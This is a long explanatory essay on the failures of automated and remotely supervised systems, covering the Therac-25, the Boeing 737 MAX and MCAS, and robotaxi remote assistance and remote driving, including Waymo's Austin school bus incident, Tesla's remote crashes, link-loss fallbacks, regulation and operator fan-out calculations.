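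The operator turned on the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine described the malfunction only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. The machine treated the stop as a low-priority pause, and she pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause.

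The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed amount, and he died five months after the accident.

The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes running at the same time finishes first.

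1. The program stored the treatment mode in memory that several routines shared. One routine used it to set the beam, and another used it to position the turntable.
2. When the operator finished entering the data, the first routine read the mode and began setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about 8 seconds.
3. If she changed the mode during that time, the turntable moved to match the new mode, but the beam kept the old settings.
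4. Nothing in the software checked that the two matched, and the screen showed the corrected entry.

The patient therefore received a beam set for X-rays while the turntable was set for electrons. The low reading on the dose display was probably also false, since a beam that strong can overload the chambers that measure it. The fault occurred only when someone typed quickly, as this experienced operator did.

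AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The centre put it back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce Malfunction 54, which took practice because they had to type so fast.

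Staff at other hospitals had also trusted AECL's assurances. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns in December 1985, the staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL had told the staff that recent changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and it later wrote that no malfunction could have caused the burns.

### When most alarms are false

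The Tyler operator continued after Malfunction 54 because the machine often stopped, and these stops had only caused inconvenience. The centre had treated more than 500 patients on it before the first accident. A simple calculation shows how operators can learn to continue despite even a sensitive alarm.

Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and an alarm catches 99% of such faults. The alarm also sounds falsely once in 1,000 hours. The share of alarms that are real is

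(0.99 × 1/100,000) / (0.99 × 1/100,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. In 100,000 hours there are 100 false alarms and, on average, one real one. An operator who works 1,000 hours a year for 40 years will hear about 40 false alarms and has only about a one-in-three chance of ever encountering the fault.

To the operator, the alarm is almost always wrong, and each false alarm makes the next easier to ignore. Whether to ignore it should depend on the stakes as well as the odds. If one alarm in 100 is real, every alarm is worth checking if the harm avoided by catching a real one is more than about 100 times the burden of a check. Delaying a treatment by a few minutes matters little compared with a patient's life, so the Therac-25's operators should have checked each time. But the machine let them continue by pressing one key and gave them no useful way to check.

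A designer who wants people to trust an alarm gains almost nothing by making it more sensitive.

| Change to the alarm | False alarms in 100,000 hours | Real alarms in 100,000 hours | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Catches every fault | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| One tenth as many false alarms | 10 | 0.99 | 9% |
| One hundredth as many false alarms | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
| Sounds only if two independent sensors agree | 0.003 | 0.98 | 99.7% |

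The last row assumes that each sensor has the original error rates and that its false signals last one minute. Two false signals would then overlap about once in 30 million hours. But the chance of missing a real fault would rise from 1% to about 2%, and the advantage disappears if the two sensors tend to fail together.

People also draw conclusions from the absence of an alarm, so fewer alarms are not always better. In the San Antonio crash, the driver received no warning in the final seconds because the car's software classified him as attentive.

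### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was steep. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

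On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how, after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds to push the nose down. The pilots moved it back with switches on their control wheels, but about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again. After they briefly extended the flaps and retracted them, this cycle repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully reverse the last few MCAS movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

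The same false reading set off several other warnings. The captain's control column shook, which normally means that the aircraft is about to stall. His airspeed and altitude displays no longer matched the first officer's, and each mismatch triggered an alert. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser, one that moves when it should not, and to cut its electrical power with two switches, but no alert indicated that procedure. MCAS also paused whenever the pilots used their trim switches, so the stabiliser moved intermittently, whereas in the simplest kind of runaway it moves continuously.

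Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure in a simulator, but it had simulated only the stabiliser's movement. Without a simulated sensor failure, the pilots felt no shaking column and saw no mismatched displays. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the crew. Boeing had rated the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to respond correctly and immediately.

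Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate for 10 seconds, a pilot who reacts after four seconds stops it less than halfway through, but one who takes more than 10 seconds has to reverse the whole movement while holding the nose up by force. Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, according to the US television station KTVQ.

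A different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. Pilots could therefore solve the problem, though these two had help from someone who was not busy flying. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the captain then reported the speed and altitude alerts but did not mention the shaking column or the two switches used to cut the power, so the next crew did not know about the remedy.

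After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that explained what a false sensor reading could do and told pilots to use the two switches. The Ethiopian crew apparently diagnosed the problem correctly and used the switches, but the stabiliser had already moved too far, and they had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose level. The flight data suggest that they restored the power about half a minute before impact, perhaps to move the stabiliser back electrically. MCAS then activated again.

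The MAX was also supposed to have an alert for when its two angle sensors disagreed, but Business Jet Traveler reported that the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet.

### Which remedies work

Independent sensors are the most direct remedy for false data. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, Boeing redesigned MCAS to activate only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and limited its input so that pilots can overcome it with the control column. When two sensors disagree, software can detect that one is wrong but not which. That is enough for MCAS, which can switch off, but a system that has to keep working needs a third sensor or some other way to choose. The sensors must also be independent of each other, unlike the two position calculations on the Royal Majesty.

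A separate physical safeguard can protect people even when every reading is wrong. The Therac-20, an earlier machine, had the same software fault that killed Therac-25 patients in Texas. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started to use it, sometimes three times a week. The physicist there traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. Leveson and Turner explain that the fault was only a nuisance because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that kept the beam off. Such a safeguard is probably the strongest protection against irreversible actions, though it requires designers to know which actions to block.

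Displays can also show how old their data are and whether they are valid. On the Royal Majesty, "last satellite position 33 hours ago" would have been much harder to overlook than "DR". A blank screen can be safer than false data, because people know that they are missing something. When the Fukushima nuclear plant lost power in 2011, its operators used car batteries to run some of the sensors, as Feary and Roth recount. But software can mark data as invalid only if it detects the fault. In 2016 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues what would happen if the angle reading was faulty, and one replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. In both crashes it kept running, because it could not detect that a high reading was false.

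To prevent hidden mode changes, the NTSB recommended that critical alarms continue until somebody turns them off. This would probably have saved the Royal Majesty, because its officers would have learned of the antenna fault shortly after leaving port. But if every mode change set off such an alarm, the crew would soon silence them by habit. It makes sense to reserve these alarms for changes that affect what a person has to do, and to show other changes quietly beside the information they affect. Each mode should also have its own label, which the Amsterdam autothrottle lacked.

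When several alarms sound at once, ranking them could help the crew decide what to do first. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop standards for tools that do this and then to require the tools. It also compared the crews' difficulties with those on Air France 447, where a series of failure messages did not help the pilots identify the blocked speed probes. But a ranking based on a wrong diagnosis can mislead the crew. On the Lion Air flight, a program that relied on the left sensor would have put the stall warning first, and the standard response to a stall is to lower the nose. Any ranking tool has to check the sensors before it interprets their readings.

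People also need to know which instructions take priority. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew received an instruction from its collision avoidance system and, almost immediately, a different one from an air traffic controller. The crew followed the controller. Studies ten years later found that some crews still did so when the two conflicted, and Feary and Roth note that they were sometimes right to.

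The best way to find out whether people will understand a failure is to test operators who do not know what is about to happen. For the MAX, this would have meant feeding the simulator a false angle-of-attack reading and letting all the resulting alerts occur. Such tests are expensive because a fault can surprise each crew only once. They also cover only failures that someone has thought of, so designers should first work out how each component could fail and what would happen next. The NTSB thought such an analysis would probably have revealed the weaknesses in the Royal Majesty's navigation system.

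Removing software bugs would not have prevented most of these accidents. Leveson and Turner found that most accidents involving computers came from mistakes in the software's requirements, and that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors. MCAS and the Royal Majesty's autopilot both worked as their designers had specified.

### Operator error or design error

Investigators who find an operator's mistake may stop looking for the design that led to it. Boeing reported that in most of the 75 fatal commercial jet accidents between 2003 and 2012, no major component had failed and the aircraft's systems had worked as designed. Feary and Roth take this to mean that designers fail to foresee how circumstances will combine, and they point out that people often rescue systems from situations nobody planned for. A manufacturer could take the same finding to mean that pilots cause most crashes.

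Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, examines the conditions at Uber behind the operator's mistake in the Tempe crash. Staff could not halt testing when they saw a safety problem, and some drivers reportedly felt under pressure to cover as many miles as possible. Uber could also put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests. These conditions do not excuse the operator for watching television at the wheel, but an investigation limited to the operator's conduct would have missed them.

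Blaming the design can also go too far. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the crash. They concluded that Boeing had set off the chain of events, but that the crash would not have happened without other factors. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the captain had shown poor technique in a stall exercise in 2015, and the airline's manuals were inconsistent and incomplete. But both pilots were experienced, with more than 4,000 hours on 737s.

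A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask whether other competent people would have done the same. Three crews met the false angle reading on the MAX, and none responded as quickly as Boeing had assumed, which suggests the design was at fault. On the Royal Majesty, the master and all three watch officers overlooked the letters on the receiver for more than a day, which suggests both poor design and poor training. But only the second officer reported a buoy he had not seen, and any careful officer would have acted on the lookouts' reports, so those failures seem to be his own. Majesty Cruise Line let him go after the accident, but that alone did not fix the receiver's alarm, a one-second chirp in the chart room.

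## Driving and advising from a distance

Someone who drives or advises a vehicle from an office sees only what the cameras film, the network carries and the screen shows, and can't feel a kerb under the wheels. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have checked their display by looking out of the window, but a remote operator has no direct view to check against.

In remote driving, a person elsewhere controls the vehicle's steering and speed, while in remote assistance the vehicle keeps driving itself and the person sends it information or advice. In both, the vehicle sends data to the person, and the person's input goes back to the vehicle.

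1. Cameras film the scene, and a computer in the vehicle compresses the video so that a mobile network can carry it.
2. The network sends the video to an operations centre. A weak signal can blur the picture or hold it up.
3. A screen displays the video, often together with the software's own reading of the scene. Zoox's staff can also see what the car intends to do next.
4. The person works out what is happening and makes a choice.
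5. The network carries the command or the advice back.
6. The vehicle acts on it, in some systems only after checking it against the sensors.

Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its display to the operator, or between the operator's command and its effect. A full exchange includes both delays, plus the time the operator takes to think.

### Driving or advising

| | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
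|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes | The person | The vehicle's software |
| What the person sends | Steering, accelerator and brake commands | An answer, an approval or a suggested path |
| What delay does | Makes every correction late | Keeps the vehicle waiting, or makes the answer out of date |
| What a lost connection does | Leaves a moving vehicle without a driver | Leaves the software driving without help |
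| Whose error can cause harm | The person's, directly | The software's, or the person's if the software accepts bad advice |

Some tools fall between driving and advising because they let a remote worker decide how the car moves, but only for a few metres. Tesla's remote staff can make a stuck car creep forwards or backwards. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, though McNamara wrote that nobody had used it outside training.

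Most robotaxi companies have chosen remote assistance. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) suspect that the companies chose it largely because it is easier to build, and argue that they should have started from the situations their vehicles cannot handle. Their example is a self-driving truck that travels between depots, mostly on highways. At roadworks with confusing lane markings, a remote driver could take over while the truck was moving and steer it for as long as necessary. A remote assistant could help only once the truck had stopped, which might block traffic, and would then have to set waypoints or interpret signs to guide it through. At a toll or weigh station, the truck has to stop anyway and the difficulty is dealing with the staff, so an assistant is usually enough.

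Hans works for Vay, a German company that sells remote driving, and so has a stake in the answer. But Hans and Walter acknowledge that the main weakness of remote driving is its need for a fast, stable connection throughout the journey, which can split its operating area into separate areas of good coverage.

### What delay costs

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long signals take to travel between their vehicles and remote staff. These are the one-way delays it published in 2026, in milliseconds.

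| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 | Not published |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a maximum delay for remote assistance, so each company in effect sets its own.

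Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds. Its staff advise and never steer, so the delays come from an assistance service, and I use them here only to illustrate what remote driving would be like over such a connection. If the remote driver takes one second to react, the car travels

distance = speed × (0.38 s + 1 s)

before it begins to respond.

| Speed | Distance during the network delay | Distance during the reaction | Total |
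|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 1.7 m | 4.5 m | 6 m |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 5.9 m | 15.6 m | 22 m |

Suppose a driver inside the car reacts in one second, brakes at 7 metres per second squared from 35 mph, and stops just short of a pedestrian. A remote driver who reacted as quickly and braked as hard would start braking 6 metres later because of the network delay, and would hit the pedestrian at about 20 mph. At 10 mph, the delay adds less than 2 metres to the stopping distance, and any collision does much less damage.

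A few tenths of a second matter much less in remote assistance than in remote driving. McNamara put the average exchange at "a matter of seconds", including the time an agent needs to review the request, and wrote that the software resolves most of its questions before the agent answers. If an exchange takes five seconds, the extra tenth of a second each way to and from the Philippines makes up 4% of it. Markey's office is right that Waymo's figures show that distance adds delay, but the agent's reading and thinking probably take far longer. A child can step off a kerb in five seconds, so an answer that was correct when the agent began typing may be wrong when it arrives.

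The companies also try to keep remote staff out of emergencies. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old girl who had crossed between stopped cars on 23 January 2026. The car braked without human help, and afterwards a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had minor injuries. Nobody could have advised the car in time over any connection, and its design did not depend on such advice, though Markey's office worries about milliseconds of delay when a car in sudden danger needs guidance.

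### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a remote agent's wrong answer sent an empty Waymo past a stopped school bus. This was not an emergency either. East Oltorf Street has two through lanes in each direction, with no divider except a left-turn lane on one side. It was daylight, clear and dry. The bus was in the right westbound lane, and the Waymo was traveling east in the left through lane.

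After the Waymo stopped, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus and there was no crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, which does not give a cause.

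So five human drivers did the same thing that morning, and the Waymo behaved better than any of them until it received help. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. But the agent was in Michigan, so the concerns about overseas staff would not apply, and Waymo's typical delay there is 150 milliseconds. The connection could have been unusually bad then, but I think the question put to the agent and the way the car used the answer deserve more attention.

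### Why the car accepted bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks would not accept an unsafe recommendation. May Mobility said its software must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) repeats McNamara's assurance that the software can reject an agent's advice.

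These assurances are plausible for advice about where to drive. If an agent draws a path through a parked van, the car's sensors can detect the van. McNamara described a Waymo that waited before following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Motional gave the example of an object in the planned path.

The Austin agent gave a different kind of advice. The car requested help identifying what it was detecting, presumably because its own reading was uncertain, so it had no independent way to be sure that the answer was wrong. A collision check would not have flagged the route past the bus either, because the route was physically clear and the danger was that a child might cross.

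The car had some evidence against the answer, since it had stopped for the bus. Its designers could require more than one person's word before it disregards that evidence. But if they require too much confirmation, remote help will be of little use, because the car will stay stopped in traffic even when the helper correctly says that the yellow vehicle ahead is a parked removal van.

### Better questions

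The prompt in Austin combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean either that it was not a school bus or that its signals were off. If Waymo asked the questions separately, an agent who missed the signals would still confirm that the vehicle was a school bus, and the software could then wait for more evidence before moving.

Agents also need to see enough to answer the question they are asked. A still image can capture a flashing light at a moment when the light is off, so a short video clip would be safer. The screen should also show how old the clip is. The NTSB did not describe what the Austin agent saw.

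A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait until the bus leaves, but a wrong "No" may lead it to drive past children. Waymo could let a single "Yes" hold the car but require a second agent to confirm a "No". If each agent wrongly answered "No" once in 100 school bus questions, and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000. Their errors would not be independent if both looked at the same bad image, so the second agent should see another camera's view or a later clip. This would double the work only on the few questions where a wrong answer could send the car into danger.

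Another option is to ask about the action instead of the object, for example "May the car pass this bus?" The agent then knows what depends on the answer. But an agent in Michigan would have to apply Texas law to answer, whereas they could answer the original question just by looking.

### The recall query

Waymo had already tried to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that on 22 September 2025 one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went on before the stop arm had retracted. NHTSA's *Investigation* PE25013 describes the incident that prompted the first federal inquiry, in which a Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and passed close to students getting off. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars in December and told NHTSA it had finished updating their software on 17 November.

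In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, and the agency will assess whether that remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

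The violations continued after the update that was supposed to stop them. Most of the incidents came after the update, but that does not show that it made things worse, because the faulty software had been on the road for only about three months before the update and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards.

Nobody outside Waymo and the agencies knows how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent. If many did, as the one on 12 January did, better bus detection will not be enough to prevent them.

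### Tesla's remote drivers

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff are allowed to drive its cars. Karen Steakley of Tesla described this as a last resort, for moving a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the three crashes Tesla has reported under remote driving. In July 2025, in Austin, the software would not move the car forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, also in Austin, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator hit a temporary barricade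 at a construction site at 9 mph. In May 2026, an operator was trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla's report called a "hidden" tree stump at 2 mph. The Houston crash caused no injuries, and neither Austin car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Tesla's crash reports cannot show how often remote driving goes wrong, because they cover only crashes and Tesla does not disclose the total number of takeovers. Electrek observes that every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, but this would be true of any set of crash reports.

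The speed limit probably made the crashes less severe, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed. A crash at 9 mph has about a fifteenth of the energy of one at 35 mph. The operators still hit a fence, a barricade and a stump, all of them stationary. Delay may have contributed, since a car at 8 mph covers 1.4 metres in 380 milliseconds. But a driver who can see a fence clearly can allow for a delay of that size, so I suspect the operators could not see well enough what was close to the car. Cameras make depth harder to judge, and a remote operator cannot feel a kerb or a slope, only see the picture tilt.

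The two Austin cars also each had a monitor on board, who was better placed than the remote operator to notice the fence or the barricade. The monitor and the operator may each have relied on the other, as can happen with two people in a test car. A company that uses both should tell the monitor exactly when to overrule the operator.

### The lever at Nogales

A control station can also cause an accident even when the operator has a perfect view and a fast connection. On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection used to patrol the Mexican border, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Its ground station had two similar consoles, either of which could fly the aircraft. The pilot flew from one, and a second person operated the camera from the other.

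The two consoles had the same levers, but the levers' functions depended on the console's task. One lever controlled the engine's fuel supply when the console was used to fly the aircraft, and the opening of the camera's iris when it was used to operate the camera. When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the camera operator's console without first matching the levers, as the checklist required. The lever on that console was in the position that cuts off fuel when the console is used for flying, so the engine stopped.

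The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. He cut the radio link on purpose, because the aircraft was programmed to respond to a lost link by climbing and flying a set route until somebody regained contact. Without engine power, it could not climb. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight and crashed, without injuring anyone.

The NTSB fairly blamed the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been supervising him. But a lever that adjusts a picture in one mode and can stop an engine in another makes this mistake easy, particularly when a pilot is hurrying because a screen has just frozen. The station's designers could have given the camera its own control, or made the software refuse the transfer until the levers matched. Designers of remote driving stations for cars face the same choice if a single workstation can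 switch between advising and driving, or between vehicles.

### When the link fails

The Predator's fallback for a lost connection relied on a working engine. Every such plan relies on something on board still working, and designers have to specify what that is.

In remote assistance, the driving software must respond when the link fails or nobody answers. McNamara wrote that a Waymo without a link can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck would pull off the freeway if nobody answered its request. Motional's cars make a controlled stop. Each plan works as long as the software can still handle the road, but a single event can leave many cars needing help at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025.

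The simplest fallback for a remotely driven car that loses its driver is to brake in a straight line, but a car behind may then hit it. Suppose the remotely driven car is doing 35 mph and another car is following one second behind. If both brake equally hard, the second car stops in time only if its driver reacts within that second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 8 metres more than the gap allows. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, report that an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers led to a similar conclusion for an urban road. They also cite a British standard, BSI Flex 1886, which describes such a stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

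Companies want remote drivers for the places where a car's own driving software cannot cope, so that software is a poor fallback if the remote link fails. In an example from Brettin and colleagues, a remote operator guides a self-driving car through roadworks that its software was not designed to handle. If the link fails halfway, the car has to fall back on that software with workers on foot around it.

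### Where remote driving is safe

Companies currently decide where to allow remote driving mainly by measuring the network. Brettin and colleagues object that no company can guarantee a connection that depends on other people's masts and on how many phones are using them. They propose letting a person drive or advise a vehicle remotely only where the vehicle could still reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, preferably using a separate system built for that purpose.

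Under this rule, the company would have to show before the trip that the car's stopping system could handle roadworks, including narrow lanes and workers. If it could, a remote operator could take the car through. If it could not, the car would have to stop before the roadworks and wait for somebody to collect it, however skilled the operator or strong the signal.

The proposal makes the safety case easier to argue, because a lost connection becomes an inconvenience the car can handle. But remote operators could no longer drive a vehicle where its software cannot, and that ability is much of the commercial appeal of remote driving. Brettin and colleagues accept this limit, though they would consider exceptions for cases such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

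Stopping safely among roadworkers is a much smaller task than driving past them, and designers can test it separately. One could object that the stopping system needs to perceive nearly everything the driving system would, and I think this is partly right, because it still has to detect people and choose where to stop. But it needs to do so for only a few seconds, and it never has to work out which of two contradictory signs to obey or when to go ahead of an oncoming truck.

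Other researchers have suggested simpler precautions. One is to keep a clear corridor ahead of the car, long enough for it to brake if the link fails. This protects whatever is in front, but a vehicle behind could still hit the braking car. Another is to plan routes around weak coverage and slow down as the signal deteriorates. Tesla's 10 mph limit makes a lost link far less dangerous, because a car braking hard from that speed stops in about a metre and a half.

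### Licences and local knowledge

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and they must have a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. The other companies require US licences, except that Motional employs a few people who cannot get one because of a disability. Markey's office considers Waymo's practice an unprecedented safety risk because a foreign test does not cover US road rules. McNamara replied that the overseas agents train on local road rules and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex tasks.

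A US licence does not guarantee that an agent knows the local rules, because each state writes its own. Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus on the other side of a road with two or more lanes in each direction, unless the road is physically divided, but California does not. An agent who learned to drive in California might therefore believe that a car could legally pass the bus on East Oltorf Street. A licence is still useful evidence that someone has driven in traffic, and it lets an employer check for drunk driving convictions. But for an agent who advises cars in several states, training and testing on each state's rules matter more.

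Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months, and tests applicants for colour blindness. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. However, the audit assessed Waymo's procedures, not how often agents answered correctly, and the Austin agent gave the wrong answer within about a year of the audit.

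Some company incentives may discourage careful answers. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional also measures how quickly its staff resolve requests. Speed matters to passengers and to the traffic behind. But remote assistance is safer than remote driving largely because the car can wait, and an agent who is rated lower for a slow answer has a reason not to take a second look. Waymo also suspends agents' certification as soon as they make a mistake, until they retrain. This protects the next passenger but may discourage agents from reporting errors that nobody else has noticed. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report safety concerns or fatigue, but it schedules them for 12-hour shifts.

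### Rules in California, Germany and Britain

The United States has no federal standards for remote staff. California adopted its own rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains. The state can also restrict a company's fleet size, speed or operating area when public safety requires it. The DMV already reviewed each of Nuro's California-based assistants before adding them to the company's permits.

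Germany regulates remote advising and remote driving separately. A self-driving vehicle must have a technical supervisor, who is responsible for compliance with traffic law but does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, as Hans and Walter describe. When the vehicle reaches its limits, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, and the remote operator then has to assess the situation. Remote driving has been covered since 1 December 2025 by an ordinance that the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* describes as a five-year trial. Companies must define where their vehicles will operate, considering network coverage, weather and traffic. The vehicles must also be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but Brettin and colleagues note that the ordinance does not specify how. A company could perhaps meet this requirement with straight-line braking,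 which was unsafe in their simulation.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to take responsibility for trips with nobody in charge on board, and leaves the detail to regulations. Standards cover some of that detail. BSI Flex 1886 calls for the vehicle to be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself when the remote link fails, and its companion, BSI Flex 1887, covers the human operator.

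The law on remote driving without such software is less settled. The Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government in 2023 that no law expressly required a driver to be inside the vehicle. It recommended banning remote driving beyond the operator's line of sight unless a safety driver is on board or the company has special permission. It also recommended banning remote driving from abroad until countries agree on how to enforce the rules. The Commission thought remote drivers should not face prosecution for failures beyond their control, such as a lost connection, and the company running the service should be responsible instead.

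## One supervisor for many vehicles

A remote driver can steer only one vehicle at a time, but a remote assistant who handles a car's request in half a minute is then free to help another, which makes remote assistance cheap. A safety driver watches one road and has to notice trouble unprompted, while Waymo's agents see a street only when a car sends a request, so they can't catch a hazard that the software has missed. They are less likely to lose focus from boredom, but a car may be stopped in traffic while it waits for help.

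### How many machines one person can run

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it as

FO = (IE + NT) / IE

FO is the fan-out. NT is the neglect tolerance, the time a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. IE is the interaction effort, roughly the time a person spends on the robot before leaving it alone again. The inverse of FO, IE / (IE + NT), is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up.

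A car that drives by itself for 59.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help takes up 1/120 of a person's time, so its fan-out is 120. If it needs the same help after 5.5 minutes, its fan-out is 12. A remotely driven car has almost no neglect tolerance, so its fan-out is close to 1.

Neglect tolerance depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that stops at every tree or rock, and so needs help more often in dense woodland. Neglect tolerance also depends on trust, because people who doubt a robot step in sooner. Making a robot slower can raise its neglect tolerance, but this doesn't help if the aim is to reach a destination.

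The formula describes a best case. A supervisor with 120 cars that each need 30 seconds of help an hour would be busy for the whole hour, and could keep up only if each request arrived just as the previous one ended. Real requests overlap, so some cars have to wait.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

A multi-server queue is a line of requests that several people share, each taking the next one when free. Three quantities describe it:

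- λ, the arrival rate, is the number of requests per hour from the whole fleet.
- s, the service time, is the average time an agent spends on a request, in hours.
- c is the number of agents on duty.

The product λs is the average number of agents the work occupies. If it is lower than c, the agents keep up in the long run, and if it is higher, the queue grows.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles. They included the specialist team for collisions and emergency services, so fewer may have been available for ordinary questions. Waymo keeps its request rate secret, but if all 3,000 cars were on the road and each sent one 30-second request an hour, λ would be 3,000 requests an hour, s would be 1/120 of an hour, and the work would occupy 25 agents.

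The next table uses the standard formula for such a queue, which the Danish engineer Agner Erlang published in 1917. The formula assumes that the cars send requests at random and independently of one another, and that some requests take much longer than others.

| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 30 s |
| 30 | 25% | 6 s |
| 35 | 4% | 3 s |
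| 40 | 0.4% | 2 s |

With 70 agents, a car would almost never wait. A manager looking at these figures might reasonably conclude that the company was overstaffed.

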